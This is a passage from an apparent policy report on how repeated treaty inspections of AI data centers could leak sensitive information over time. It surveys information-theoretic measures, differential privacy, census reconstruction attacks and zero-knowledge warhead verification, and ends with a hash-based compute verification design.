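A related problem arises when several offices hold different pieces of a secret. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) built scenarios in which several AI agents each held a share of the data. No single agent's answer revealed the sensitive fact, but an observer could infer it by combining the answers with outside knowledge. They tested two defenses. Having each agent try to infer what the person asking wanted reduced leakage but made the agents less useful to honest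 users. Having the agents consult one another before answering protected the secret with less loss of usefulness. The managers of 20 sites who reply to inspectors separately are in a similar position, and a state would probably need one office that sees all their answers before they go out.

Correct guesses can also be mistaken for leaks. In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) created 16 synthetic firms, each with a public record covering 18 months, and asked six readers, four of them language models, 128 questions about the firms' private affairs. No reader answered 56 of the questions correctly for any firm. Giving the most common answer every time, without reading anything, produced 479 correct answers out of 1,842. Al Ameen's program got 512 right, but 465 of those came from that same guess. For example, if most firms are not about to be bought, a reader who always answers "no"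 when asked about a sale will usually be right, although nothing has leaked.

The same test should apply to claims about Site 1. If half of all large data centers in a country did some military work, a model that said Site 1 did would have a 50% chance of being right without using any reports. The test should therefore measure how much more accurate the model is with the reports than without them. Al Ameen's study is a preprint by one researcher and covers invented firms, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the need for this comparison doesn't depend on them.

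Al Ameen's results also suggest caution about what outsiders can infer from hiring. One of the program's rules took a low, steady rate of job advertisements as a sign that a firm was hiring steadily. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for guessing, but that is a poor basis for accusing a laboratory of preparing a secret training run. On the other hand, when Al Ameen added one more reader to the group, the number of questions that nobody could answer fell from 61 to 56, so what can be learned from a set of records depends on who has read it so far.

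### When the fact is already public

An inspection adds little when outsiders already know what it would reveal. If the company in the earlier example had published the number of chips and the length of its run, outsiders' estimate of the training compute would have had the same 2.5-fold range before and after the inspection. The reports would still help inspectors check the company's claims, but would give a rival almost no new information about the run.

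Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, as updated in September 2026, estimates that Google's Omaha site has computing power equal to about 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips, that its computers draw 237 megawatts, and that it cost $9.0 billion. The page also lists four types of Google chip that the site probably contains, and projects that its computing power will more than quadruple by the third quarter of 2028. An inspector who confirmed that Omaha was a very large site with Google's own chips would reveal nothing that a rival couldn't read online.

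The same page describes Google DeepMind's use of the site as speculative, so an inspector would learn a good deal by finding out which teams used the chips and for what. Even confirming the size would have some value, because the current estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4. The Ajman announcements show why a rival might not accept a company's own figures as settled.

A state could reduce what each inspection reveals by publishing more in advance, but its rival would still learn the same facts, and so would other countries and competitors. Publishing makes sense for facts that satellites will expose anyway, such as a building's location and approximate power, but much less sense for utilization, which outsiders cannot photograph.

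Public information also reveals more about some countries than others. Epoch AI's database consists mostly of American sites, and Epoch notes that access to permits varies greatly around the world. The Federation of American Scientists' study recommends satellite monitoring particularly for less transparent countries, naming China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. An American inspector in China might therefore learn more from the same visit than a Chinese inspector in the United States, who could have already read much of the information in a county permit file. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for something in return, while the Americans could answer that the information about their own sites had been public for years.

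## How cumulative leakage can be measured

Negotiators worried about leakage from 800 inspections might want a leakage budget, an agreed limit on the total that a series of releases may disclose. To set one, they need a unit for adding up what each release discloses. Computer scientists have proposed several units, which do not all measure the same thing.

### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If inspectors at the 20 sites send home only a pass or a fail after each visit, the 800 verdicts carry at most 800 bits. This limit holds regardless of what the inspecting party already knows or how good its analysts become.

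Most verdicts carry much less than a bit, because everyone expects them. If a site passes with probability p, the average information in its verdict is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If each site passes 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the entropy H of each verdict is about 0.081 bits, and all 800 verdicts carry about 65 bits. A pass gives about 0.014 bits and a fail about 6.6. The total is lower if one site's verdict helps predict another's.

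Bit counts help compare kinds of release. The few kilobytes of output that Baker and colleagues thought might leak an algorithm amount to tens of thousands of bits, far more than ten years of verdicts would release. A series of 800 verdicts could not leak a model with billions of parameters.

But the number of bits released does not measure harm. Whether Site 1 does military work and whether its visitors' parking lot was full each take one bit to report. A year of hourly roof temperatures might take thousands of bits and would probably do little harm. The harm also depends on what the rival can combine with the release. For example, the count of 70,000 chips on the declared run became more revealing when the company told its investors about its cloud customers. The 800-bit ceiling also covers only the official verdicts, not what the inspectors remember or the twenty-minute wait at one door.

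### Measuring what remains uncertain

Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, starts from a particular secret. *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021) defines leakage as the initial uncertainty about the secret minus the uncertainty that remains. Suppose the secret is which of the 20 sites hosts a military program, and a rival initially thinks all 20 are equally likely, so its uncertainty is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. If it learns that the program is at one of ten particular sites, its uncertainty falls to about 3.3 bits, so one bit has leaked.

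*An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) applies this idea to attackers who try to work out a device's encryption key by timing the device or measuring its power use while it encrypts data. The model gives the attacker's remaining uncertainty as a function of the number of measurements. The attacker can choose each measurement based on earlier results, so the model includes attack strategies, which specify what the attacker will do after each possible result. To be safe, a defender assumes the attacker will use the best available strategy.

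The same calculation works for the military program. The table compares a rival that may ask only whether the program is at one named site with one that may ask whether it is in any group of sites.

| Questions answered | Uncertainty left, one site at a time (bits) | Uncertainty left, any group of sites (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
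| 4 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 0 |

After five yes-or-no answers each, the second rival has found the program, while the first still has 15 sites to consider unless it has been lucky. A treaty that limits which questions inspectors may ask, for example by fixing a compliance threshold, can therefore protect more than one that limits only how many they ask.

A small drop in average uncertainty can accompany a serious loss. In the earlier example of elimination, inspectors found nothing at 19 of the 20 sites, with a 10 percent chance of missing the program if they visited the site that housed it. The rival's uncertainty falls only from 4.3 to about 3.7 bits, but the chance that its best guess, Site 20, is correct rises from 5 to 34 percent. A state worried about sabotage would care more about that chance than about the average.

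The method also needs a list of the possible secrets and an estimate of how likely the rival thinks each one is. Designers of encryption hardware can supply this, because they know how many keys exist and usually choose keys at random. But an inspected party would have to guess what its rival believes. If a spy at Site 20 had already told the rival about the program, the same inspection reports would leak nothing more about it.

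### Differential privacy

Differential privacy avoids that guess. Researchers devised it in the 2000s so that organizations could publish statistics about groups without exposing individuals. It requires the report that a procedure produces to be hard to tell apart from the report it would have produced without any one person's record.

Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, give the standard definition. A randomized procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible reports,

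Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S]

The parameter epsilon (ε), which Apple capped in its software, is the maximum privacy loss. At an epsilon of 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including the record can make any report at most about 10.5 percent more likely.

Suppose Site 1 has 3,000 customers, and each quarterly report gives the number with a random error. The inspected party wants to hide whether a certain arms manufacturer is one of them. Adding or removing one customer changes the count by one, so the site can achieve an epsilon of 0.1 by drawing the error from a Laplace distribution centered at zero with a standard deviation of about 14 customers. A rival that initially put the chance that the manufacturer is a customer at 50 percent could raise its estimate to at most 52.5 percent after reading one report. That limit holds even if the rival already knows every other customer.

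Repeated reports add up, which researchers call composition. Under basic composition, the total epsilon is simply the sum:

ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

Forty reports at 0.1 each come to 4.0, and 800 reports come to 80. Advanced composition often gives a lower total in exchange for a small allowance, delta (δ), which is roughly the probability that the limit fails. For k reports with the same epsilon,

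ε_total = ε √(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With a delta of one in a million, the total is about 3.7 for 40 reports and about 23 for 800. The reduction is small at 40 reports because the advanced formula gives a lower total than the simple sum only after about 35. At a total of 4.0, the rival in the example could in principle go from 50 percent to 98 percent confidence. A limit of 23 is too loose to offer meaningful protection.

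The total of 23 applies only if the manufacturer rents chips at all 20 sites. If it uses only Site 1, the 760 reports from the other sites do not depend on its activity, and the total stays at about 3.7. Accounting for each site separately therefore works for a secret confined to one site, but it undercounts the exposure of a project spread across several.

These totals are also worst cases. A rival that averaged Site 1's 40 customer counts would be off by about 2.2 customers, more than twice the difference it was trying to detect. If the manufacturer were at every site and the rival averaged the errors in 800 such counts, it would be off by only about half a customer and could probably detect the difference.

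The two states could instead set a limit on total leakage first and divide it among the visits. A total of 1, shared equally over Site 1's 40 visits, allows 0.025 per report, with a typical error of about 57 customers. Inspectors could accept that error if they only wanted to know whether the site served dozens or thousands of customers.

### Keeping account as the questions change

The composition formulas assume that the states fix the epsilon of every report in advance. But inspectors who find something odd will want to ask more, and how much more depends on the answers. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers et al., 2016) introduced two accounting tools for this situation. A privacy odometer keeps a running total of the privacy loss. A privacy filter blocks the next release if it would take the total past a set limit.

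With basic composition, both tools only have to add up the privacy losses. *DDUO* (2021), a paper on software that tracks privacy loss, notes that choosing epsilon along the way then doesn't worsen the bounds. With advanced composition, this choice makes them slightly worse.

Suppose Site 1 has a budget of 4.0 for the ten years. Thirty routine reports use 3.0, and an investigation of an odd reading uses another 0.5. The remaining 0.5 covers only five of the last ten routine reports, so the filter would end reporting 15 months early. A state planning a forbidden run could cause a few innocent anomalies in the early years, let inspectors use up the budget investigating them, and start the run when the reports stopped. The treaty would therefore have to exempt the compliance checks from the filter and apply it only to additional statistics. The inspected party would then have no limit on how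 much the compliance checks revealed.

Running totals need their own method because an early event affects every later total. Suppose inspectors receive, each quarter, the number of jobs Site 1 has completed since the treaty began, and the states allow an epsilon of 1 for any one job over the decade. If the site added a new random error to each of the 40 totals, a job completed in the first quarter would affect all 40. Each total could then have an epsilon of only 1/40, and its typical error would be about 57 jobs. The site could instead add a random error to each quarter's count and sum the results. Each job would then affect only one noisy count, so each count could use the full epsilon of 1, and the final total would typically be off by about nine jobs.

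When reports are frequent, the errors in a simple sum grow large. A better method is to add errors to counts for blocks of one period, two periods, four periods and so on, and build each total from as few blocks as possible. For hourly reports over ten years, a total needs at most 16 blocks, and its typical error is at most about 96 jobs, compared with about 420 for the simple sum at the end of the decade. For 40 quarterly reports, the block method is worse than the simple sum, so it would suit continuous monitoring better than visits.

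### Safe releases that become unsafe together

Older methods of anonymizing data have no measure like epsilon that can be added up across releases. A common one, called k-anonymity, blurs details such as age and address until each person shares them with at least k − 1 others. Ganta and colleagues imagined two hospitals that each published patient records this way. An employer knows that Alice is 28, lives in a certain zip code and recently visited both hospitals. She could be any of four patients in the first hospital's table and any of six in the second's, but only one illness, AIDS, appears in both groups. The employer therefore learns her diagnosis, even though each hospital followed its own rule correctly.

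They then tested the attack on two census databases. From each they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, anonymized the samples separately in groups of at least five, and treated occupation as the secret. Comparing the two releases revealed the exact occupation of about 12 percent of the shared people in one database and about 60 percent in the other. Stricter rules that required a variety of occupations within each group also failed, because two varied lists of occupations may have only one in common. The attack assumed that the analyst could always find the right group for each person. With one anonymization method, a simple technique found it about 70 percent of the time.

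A treaty that replaced site names with groups would have the same weakness. One report might disclose that a defense contractor works at Site 3, 8, 12 or 17, and another that it works at Site 5, 8, 14 or 20. If the contractor uses only one site, it must be Site 8. Ganta and colleagues found that larger groups protected better against additional releases, but groups can't be very large when there are only 20 sites.

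*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), on how statistical agencies should judge risk, points out that an agency may have to scrap a planned publication because it interacts with earlier ones, even if the agency judged each to be low-risk on its own. This can happen when the agency has no way to account for how risk accumulates across publications. Similarly, an inspected party might discover in the eighth year that the next routine report, which it has already promised to provide, would reveal sensitive information when combined with earlier reports.

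Adding random errors to the answers does not solve the problem if the errors are too small for the number of questions. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this for a database of n records, each a 0 or a 1, where an analyst asks for the totals of many randomly chosen groups of records. According to Choromanski and Malkin's summary, if the errors are much smaller than √n, a simple algorithm can reconstruct a large share of the database, whatever pattern the errors follow. The square root matters because the number of 1s in a random group varies by roughly that much, so much smaller errors leave most of the variation visible. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* traces the definition of differential privacy directly to this discovery.

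Suppose Site 1 keeps its chips in 1,000 racks, some of which do military work. If inspectors could choose random groups of racks and learn how many in each group did military work, to within two or three, the error would be far below the square root of 1,000, which is about 32. A few thousand answers would then identify nearly all of the military racks. A sensible treaty would not allow that question, but inspectors might reasonably ask for the total power draw of random groups of racks. Those totals could serve as a substitute if military work drew unusual amounts of power.

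Some attacks of this type reveal almost nothing until the number of questions is about as large as the number of records, and then reveal most of the records at once. So an inspected party that saw no harm in the first few years could not safely assume that the next few would be harmless.

### The reconstruction of the 2010 census

The largest demonstration on real data used the 2010 United States census, which counted 308.7 million people. The Census Bureau kept individual records confidential but published more than 150 billion totals, many of them for single city blocks. Before computing these totals, it swapped some households' records between locations to protect unusual people, and it assumed that the totals needed no further protection.

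*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023; final version in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, 2025) tested that assumption for the Bureau. Its simplest case is a block in Yankton, South Dakota. One table shows that the block has a single resident, who is white. Another shows that this resident is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. Anyone can combine the three tables into a full description that none of them contains.

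For larger blocks, software searched for a set of individual records that matched all the totals in 34 sets of tables. A second calculation showed how much any two matching sets could differ. In 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set fits. For those people, an outsider using public data can recover the block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity in the Bureau's swapped file and prove that the recovery is exact.

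An earlier version of the analysis used 32 of the 34 sets and solved the records of 82.9 million people exactly. Adding the other two sets, which contained only totals by race, raised that number by 14.3 million. The increase directly measures cumulative leakage, because the effect of the two harmless-looking releases depended on the 32 that were already public.

An inspection regime would publish far fewer numbers per unknown than the census tables in the analysis, which contained about 16 independent statistics for every person. Ten figures from each of 40 visits to Site 1 would give inspectors 400 figures about 100,000 chips, far too few to work out what each chip did. But they could easily work out how the site divided its chips among five halls, if that division stayed the same and the figures covered different combinations of halls. A series of reports can therefore reveal a secret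 sooner if it has fewer components.

### The dispute over the census results

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions could fit the tables. Abowd and colleagues largely answer this objection by calculating that, even counting the blocks with several solutions, no more than 20.1 percent of the records nationwide could differ from the confidential file.

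Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, made the opposite criticism, that reconstruction was so easy that it amounted to looking up a few tables. They calculated that, with broader age and race categories, simple arithmetic could reconstruct everyone in 88 percent of inhabited blocks. But they denied that this exposed anybody. The reconstructed records have no names, so the Bureau attached names from commercial databases by matching people on block, sex and age. Only 17.4 percent of Americans are unique in their block by sex and age group. If ten white, non-Hispanic women aged 22 to 24 live on a block, the Bureau could assign their names in any order and count all ten identifications as confirmed. Muralidhar and Ruggles added that nobody had documented a real identification from these tables.

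Their criticism weakens the Bureau's early claim, which Muralidhar puts at 179 million people identified. It does less to weaken the narrower claim that Abowd and colleagues now emphasize, which covers 3.4 million people who were unique in their block by sex and age and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common on the block. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity on the block would be wrong for all of them, but the simulated attacker inferred theirs correctly 95 percent of the time. According to *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025), these people are about 1 percent of the population. The result comes from a simulation that assumes the attacker knows each person's name, address, sex and age.

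For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau switched to a system based on differential privacy. According to Muralidhar and Ruggles, the Bureau started with an epsilon of 4.2 and raised it in steps to 39.91 for data on individuals, after people who used the trial data complained that it was inaccurate. At that level e^ε is about 2 × 10^17, so the formal guarantee is practically meaningless, and Muralidhar and Ruggles conclude that the published data offer neither privacy nor accuracy. Abowd and colleagues say that the system defeated their reconstruction-based attacks and kept the data accurate enough for drawing voting districts. These claims are compatible because a large epsilon allows a large privacy loss but does not cause one. Inspectors would be in the same position as the data users who complained, and could be expected to press for a higher epsilon whenever errors got in their way.

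In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned the addition of random errors to the Bureau's statistics. Under the order, reproduced in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Bureau should preferably publish less detailed figures and may withhold figures only as a last resort. A department spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate use of random errors had undermined confidence in the data (Montana Public Radio, 2026). Abowd, formerly the Bureau's chief scientist, predicted a drastic loss of detail. The US government may also refuse to accept random errors in a rival's inspection reports.

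### Hiding a record and checking a facility

Differential privacy is designed to prevent readers from learning anything about a person that they could not have learned without that person's record. A treaty requires nearly the opposite for a facility, because inspectors have to learn whether Site 1 in particular complied. If an inspection treated Site 1's conduct as the record to hide and gave a verdict with an epsilon of 0.1, a violating site would be at most 1.105 times as likely to fail as a complying one. If complying sites failed 1 percent of the time, inspectors would catch at most 1.1 percent of violations. Catching 90 percent with the same rate of false alarms would take an epsilon of at least 4.5 for a single visit.

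The states could protect a smaller unit, such as one computing job, but whether this works depends on the size of the job. At 40 percent efficiency, a forbidden run takes about 69 million chip-hours. Suppose trusted hardware reports the chip-hours used for undeclared work, with a random error, and inspectors know the usual total. To hide any job of up to 1 million chip-hours at an epsilon of 0.1, the typical error must be about 14 million chip-hours. A forbidden run would still stand out. If inspectors raised an alarm whenever the reported figure exceeded the usual total by more than half of 69 million, they would miss about 1.6 percent of forbidden runs and raise a false alarm at about 1.6 percent of visits. Over ten years, there would be nearly an even chance of at least one false alarm.

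The same method cannot hide the military work on Site 1's 6,000 chips. That work uses about 13 million chip-hours a quarter, so the typical error would have to be about 185 million, close to the site's total quarterly capacity. With an error that large, the inspecting party could not detect a forbidden run or learn much else from the reports. A larger epsilon would reduce the error, but the military work would appear in all 40 reports, so the privacy losses would add up.

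Differential privacy can fail to protect a secret even when epsilon is small. Suppose Site 1 ran 5,000 jobs in a quarter and reported their average efficiency, counting each job equally. No single job can change the average by more than 0.02 percentage points, so adding a random error of about 0.3 points is enough for an epsilon of 0.1. The report would hide each individual job but still reveal to a competitor that the site's efficiency is about 40 percent, which is the trade secret. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this because the competitor would have learned the same thing if any one job had been left out.

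### What a budget could cover

A leakage budget could reliably cover the official outputs. The states could limit the number of answers, list the permitted questions, and fix the possible replies, which would cap the number of bits the answers can reveal. They could use epsilon, the differential privacy parameter, to limit what statistics reveal about individual customers, employees or small jobs, provided each is a small part of the total. For a named secret with a known set of possible values, such as the location of the military program, the inspected party could calculate how much the outputs would reduce the rival's uncertainty, under several assumptions about what the rival already knows.

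The treaty would have to specify how to count the compliance answer in each account. If an honest pass used up the budget for collateral information, the inspected party could end verification by complying for long enough. If all compliance-related answers were exempt, an inspecting party would have a reason to describe every question as compliance-related.

No formula can budget for what inspectors see on the way to the chip hall, or for site-wide facts they need to judge compliance, such as the number of chips. The states also cannot cap the harm, because they would disagree about how much a fact was worth, and an inspected party that explained why a fact was valuable would be telling its rival what to target.

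For these releases, the inspected party's only way to measure leakage would be to have its own analysts answer questions about the site with and without the inspection records, the same comparison already suggested for language models. The difference in accuracy would be a minimum estimate of the leakage, because a foreign intelligence service might have better analysts or additional sources.

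## Inspection methods that limit what accumulates

Besides measuring leakage, an inspected party can press for reports that reveal less when a rival combines them. The methods range from rounding a number to installing equipment that nobody has built yet. All of them still let the rival learn something over 800 visits, and most also make cheating easier or inspection more expensive.

### Fixed verdicts, rounding and delay

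The simplest method is to fix the question and allow only a pass or a fail. If each site passes 99 percent of the time, the 800 verdicts carry about 65 bits, and the rival mainly collects a list of about eight failures, with their places and dates. The states could reduce this information further by having inspectors issue one verdict a quarter for all 20 sites together. The joint verdict would be a pass about 82 percent of the time, and 40 of them would carry about 27 bits. But a joint fail would not identify the site responsible, so inspectors would have to look again at all 20. On these figures, they would do so about seven times in ten years, and would probably reveal more than the joint verdicts had withheld.

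Averaging repeated reports does not undo rounding, because a rounded figure stays the same for as long as the true one does. If Site 1 reported its chips to the nearest 10,000, forty reports of 100,000 would reveal no more than the first. Rounding protects less when the true count changes. If the site started with 100,000 chips and added 1,000 every quarter, its report would jump to 110,000 at the sixth quarterly visit, when the true count reached 105,000, and to 120,000 ten visits later. A rival that assumed steady growth would know the true count on each of those dates to within about 1,000 chips, and could calculate the growth rate from the time between them.

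Rounding one site's count could also let a cheater hide chips, as rounding the national total would. A site with 104,000 chips could move 9,000 of them to a hidden building and still report 100,000. At the speeds assumed for Site 1, those 9,000 chips would reach the treaty's threshold in under a year.

Delaying reports protects facts that go out of date, such as a list of jobs, but not lasting ones, such as a floor plan. It hardly reduces the total, since with a one-year delay the rival would still hold 36 of Site 1's 40 reports after ten years. It also gives a violator time, since Site 1 could finish a forbidden run in 29 days. The states could avoid that by sending the verdict at once and the details a year later. The site would hand over a commitment to the details at each visit, so that it could not rewrite them in the meantime.

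### Noise drawn once and reused

Averaging reports works because each one has a new random error. A site can defeat it by drawing the error once and reusing it in every report. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes how Google used this principle to collect statistics from its Chrome browser.

RAPPOR starts from randomized response, a survey technique from the 1960s. To answer a sensitive yes-or-no question, a person secretly flips a coin. On tails they tell the truth, and on heads they flip again and let the second coin choose the answer. The answer is true 75 percent of the time, so a researcher can estimate how many people in a crowd would truthfully say yes, while each person can deny their own answer. The privacy protection fails if the researcher asks the same person many times and the person flips new coins each time. Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that after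 75 yeses in 100 answers, the chance that the truth is "no" is around one in 10^24.

A browser running RAPPOR therefore draws a random answer once for each value, called the permanent randomized response, and stores it to use in place of the truth from then on. The browser also adds fresh noise to the stored answer before each report. An observer with enough reports can average away the fresh noise, but will learn only the stored answer, which may be wrong. Google added the fresh noise because an answer that never changed could be used to track a user. A treaty would need the fresh noise if it hid its sites behind code names, since a site that always reported an efficiency of 43.17 percent would be easy to recognize, but not if it named them.

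Suppose Site 1 does military work and inspectors ask about it at every visit. With new coin flips for each answer, the rival should hear about 30 yeses in 40 answers, which would multiply its odds that the site does military work by about 3.5 billion. If one "yes" is stored and repeated instead, 40 answers would multiply the odds by three, the same as one answer.

The table applies the same idea to efficiency, with an error of 4 percentage points in each report. It shows the typical error a rival's estimate would have, in percentage points.

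| What the rival estimates | New error at each visit | Same error reused |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1's efficiency, after 1 visit | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Site 1's efficiency, after 40 visits | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Average efficiency of all 20 sites, after one quarter | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average efficiency of all 20 sites, after 800 visits | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Reuse stops the rival from learning more about Site 1 over time, but the rival can still average across sites in the first quarter because each site has its own error.

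Reused noise also fails to hide changes in the figure. If Site 1's error is 3 points, the site reports 43 percent when the truth is 40 and 45 percent when the truth is 42, so the rival learns that efficiency rose by exactly 2 points. The site could instead draw a new error whenever the figure changed, as RAPPOR does for each new value. The report might then fall from 43 to 38, and the rival would learn only that the figure had changed. But a figure that changed at every visit would get a new error each time, and the rival could fit a trend line through the reports as before. Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that asks people for their age in days, every day. It would eventually reveal their ages unless it stopped asking or increased the noise exponentially.

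A single disclosure outside the inspection reports can reveal a reused error. If the company told investors that Site 1 had reached 40 percent in a quarter when the inspection report gave 43, the rival could subtract to find the error and correct all the other reports, including old ones.

Inspectors benefit from seeing changes too. A forbidden run that began in the third year would appear as a clean jump in the undeclared chip-hours. But a violation already under way at the first visit would be part of the starting level, and the error could hide it for ten years. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the site had drawn its error at random rather than chosen a convenient one.

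### Information barriers

Arms control researchers face a harder version of this problem with nuclear warheads, because an inspector who measures a warhead closely enough to know that it is genuine has probably learned something about its design. One answer is an information barrier, an automated instrument that takes the sensitive measurement, analyzes it internally and shows only a green or a red light. In a project from 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA confirmed only that an item contained plutonium, that the plutonium met a minimum mass, and that its mix of isotopes fell within set limits.

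The host must be sure that the instrument leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged it. Both are hard to establish for electronics. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, points out another weakness. Once the two sides agree on thresholds, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating the instrument will miss, such as removing plutonium down to the minimum mass.

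After 800 visits over ten years, the inspecting party would have seen 800 lights and had 800 chances to exploit a flaw in the instrument and obtain the measurement behind the light. If that risk were 1 in 10,000 at each visit, and independent between visits, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8 percent. A flaw built into every copy of the instrument would be worse, because the inspecting party could exploit it at every visit.

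### Zero-knowledge checks on warheads

Glaser and colleagues wanted to avoid taking the sensitive measurement at all. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers introduced such proofs in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser 2015).

The 2012 paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts. If the two totals match, the bags held equal numbers, but Bob cannot tell how many marbles came from a bag. If Alice rigs one pair, Bob has only a 1 in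 10 chance of leaving it until last, and they can repeat the game until he is satisfied.

The bags stand for two warheads, one that the inspector already knows is genuine and one that the host claims is identical. The marbles stand for the neutrons that pass through each warhead and reach a detector. According to a later report, *A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification*, an instrument that never measures sensitive information does not have to hide it.

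The random preload protects the secret only if the host uses it once. In one version of the scheme, each detector counts from 0 to 7 and then starts again at 0. If the host preloads a detector with 5 and the warhead adds 4, the inspector reads 1, which could result from any warhead count, depending on the preload. But if the host used the same preload for a different type of warhead that added 6, the inspector would read 3 and know that the second warhead had added 2 more than the first. Anyone who saw the preload could work out both measurements.

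*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of a related design, with steel and aluminum cubes in place of a warhead. The detectors record neutrons as bubbles. The host preloads each detector with as many bubbles as a genuine object will block, so a genuine object brings every detector to about 1,200, the same as with no object and no preload. In the test, a genuine object gave the expected flat result. Three of the four altered objects were obvious. The fourth, in which an aluminum cube replaced a steel one, gave a result that chance alone would produce about 1.3 percent of the time, so a real inspection would have needed more tests.

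The inspector randomly assigns preloaded detectors to objects, so a host cannot reliably match a false preload to a false warhead. If there are ten objects and the inspection has a 10 percent chance of missing a mismatch, a cheating host would have up to a 19 percent chance of escaping detection in one round. A second independent round would cut that to under 4 percent.

Repeated inspections can still leak some information through the preloads. The host makes the preloads from its own neutron pictures of the warhead. These pictures contain random errors, which are larger where more neutrons get through. If the host makes every preload from the same pictures, the same errors recur in every inspection. Philippe and colleagues warn that this could leak information when inspectors check a large number of items.

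If half the neutrons get through to one detector, a preload based on a single picture would be off by about 24 bubbles, the square root of 600. In one inspection, chance moves the final count by about 35 bubbles, which hides the error. After 800 inspections of the same type of warhead, the average count would be accurate to about 1.2 bubbles, and an error of 24 would stand out. One error would reveal little, but errors from many detectors could show where the warhead was thick and where it was thin. The host could easily prevent this by averaging about 400 pictures, which would bring the repeated error down to 1.2 bubbles.

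The preloads have to stay hidden, because in this version each one is a negative of the secret picture. Physics World pointed out that the host needs electronics to make a preload, that a spy could listen in on those electronics, and that inspectors need to know the host used a real warhead and not a decoy. The secrecy guarantee also covers only a host that follows the rules. A host that tampers with the preloads may expose its own secrets, which Philippe and colleagues regard as a possible deterrent.

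Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016), in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, use a foil to mask the measurement. An X-ray beam passes through the warhead, where each isotope absorbs particular energies, and then strikes the foil, whose composition the host keeps secret. Inspectors measure only the radiation that comes back from the foil, and compare each candidate's result with that of a known warhead. In simulations that Danagoulian presented, replacing weapons-grade plutonium with uranium-238 shifted the signal by 107 standard errors. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, tested the method on warhead stand-ins and could distinguish genuine from hoax objects with high confidence in realistic measurement times.

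The foil works much like a reused error. To simplify, suppose the reading is the share of the beam that gets through the warhead multiplied by the strength of the foil. A reading of 30 could mean a share of one half and a foil of strength 60, or a share of 30 percent and a foil of strength 100. Measuring a thousand identical warheads with the same foil would give 30 every time, so the inspector still couldn't tell which was correct. But an inspector who also measured the foil without a warhead and read 60 would know that half the beam gets through. If the host used the same foil for another type of warhead and the reading was 24, the inspector would know that the second type lets through 80 percent as much as the first. So the host should make a new foil for each type and never let inspectors measure a foil without a warhead.

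According to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023), decades of research have still not produced a fully worked-out protocol. The methods would also be hard to transfer to a data center, because they compare an object with a reference that stays the same. A warhead design may not change for decades, but Site 1's work changes from week to week, so its owner would constantly have to make new references while inspectors watched.

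### Hashes, random challenges and a minimal result

Digital records suit a changing site better. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) builds on the gateway proposal that Cankaya led. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The design records everything, shows the inspecting party almost none of it, and examines random samples afterwards. At Site 1 it would work as follows.

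1. A splitter in the optical fiber copies all the traffic between a group of servers and the outside.
2. A network tap that the inspecting party trusts computes a hash, the kind of fingerprint used for a commitment, for each group of data packets. The tap does not interpret the contents. It adds no timestamps either, because a dishonest tap could hide a message in the last digits of the time.
3. The hashes pass through the site's own equipment, which sends them on in batches to erase any signal hidden in the light or the timing. Both sides store the hashes, and the site recomputes them to check that the tap sent nothing else.
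4. The site keeps the original data and writes a manifest, which lists what it claims each stretch of traffic was.
5. Later, the inspecting party challenges a random sample of hashes through a one-way link. The site feeds the matching data to computers in a sealed room on its own premises, including one that each side trusts and one that a third party trusts.
6. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, reruns the computation to see whether it gives the recorded output, and checks whether the work complied with the rules.
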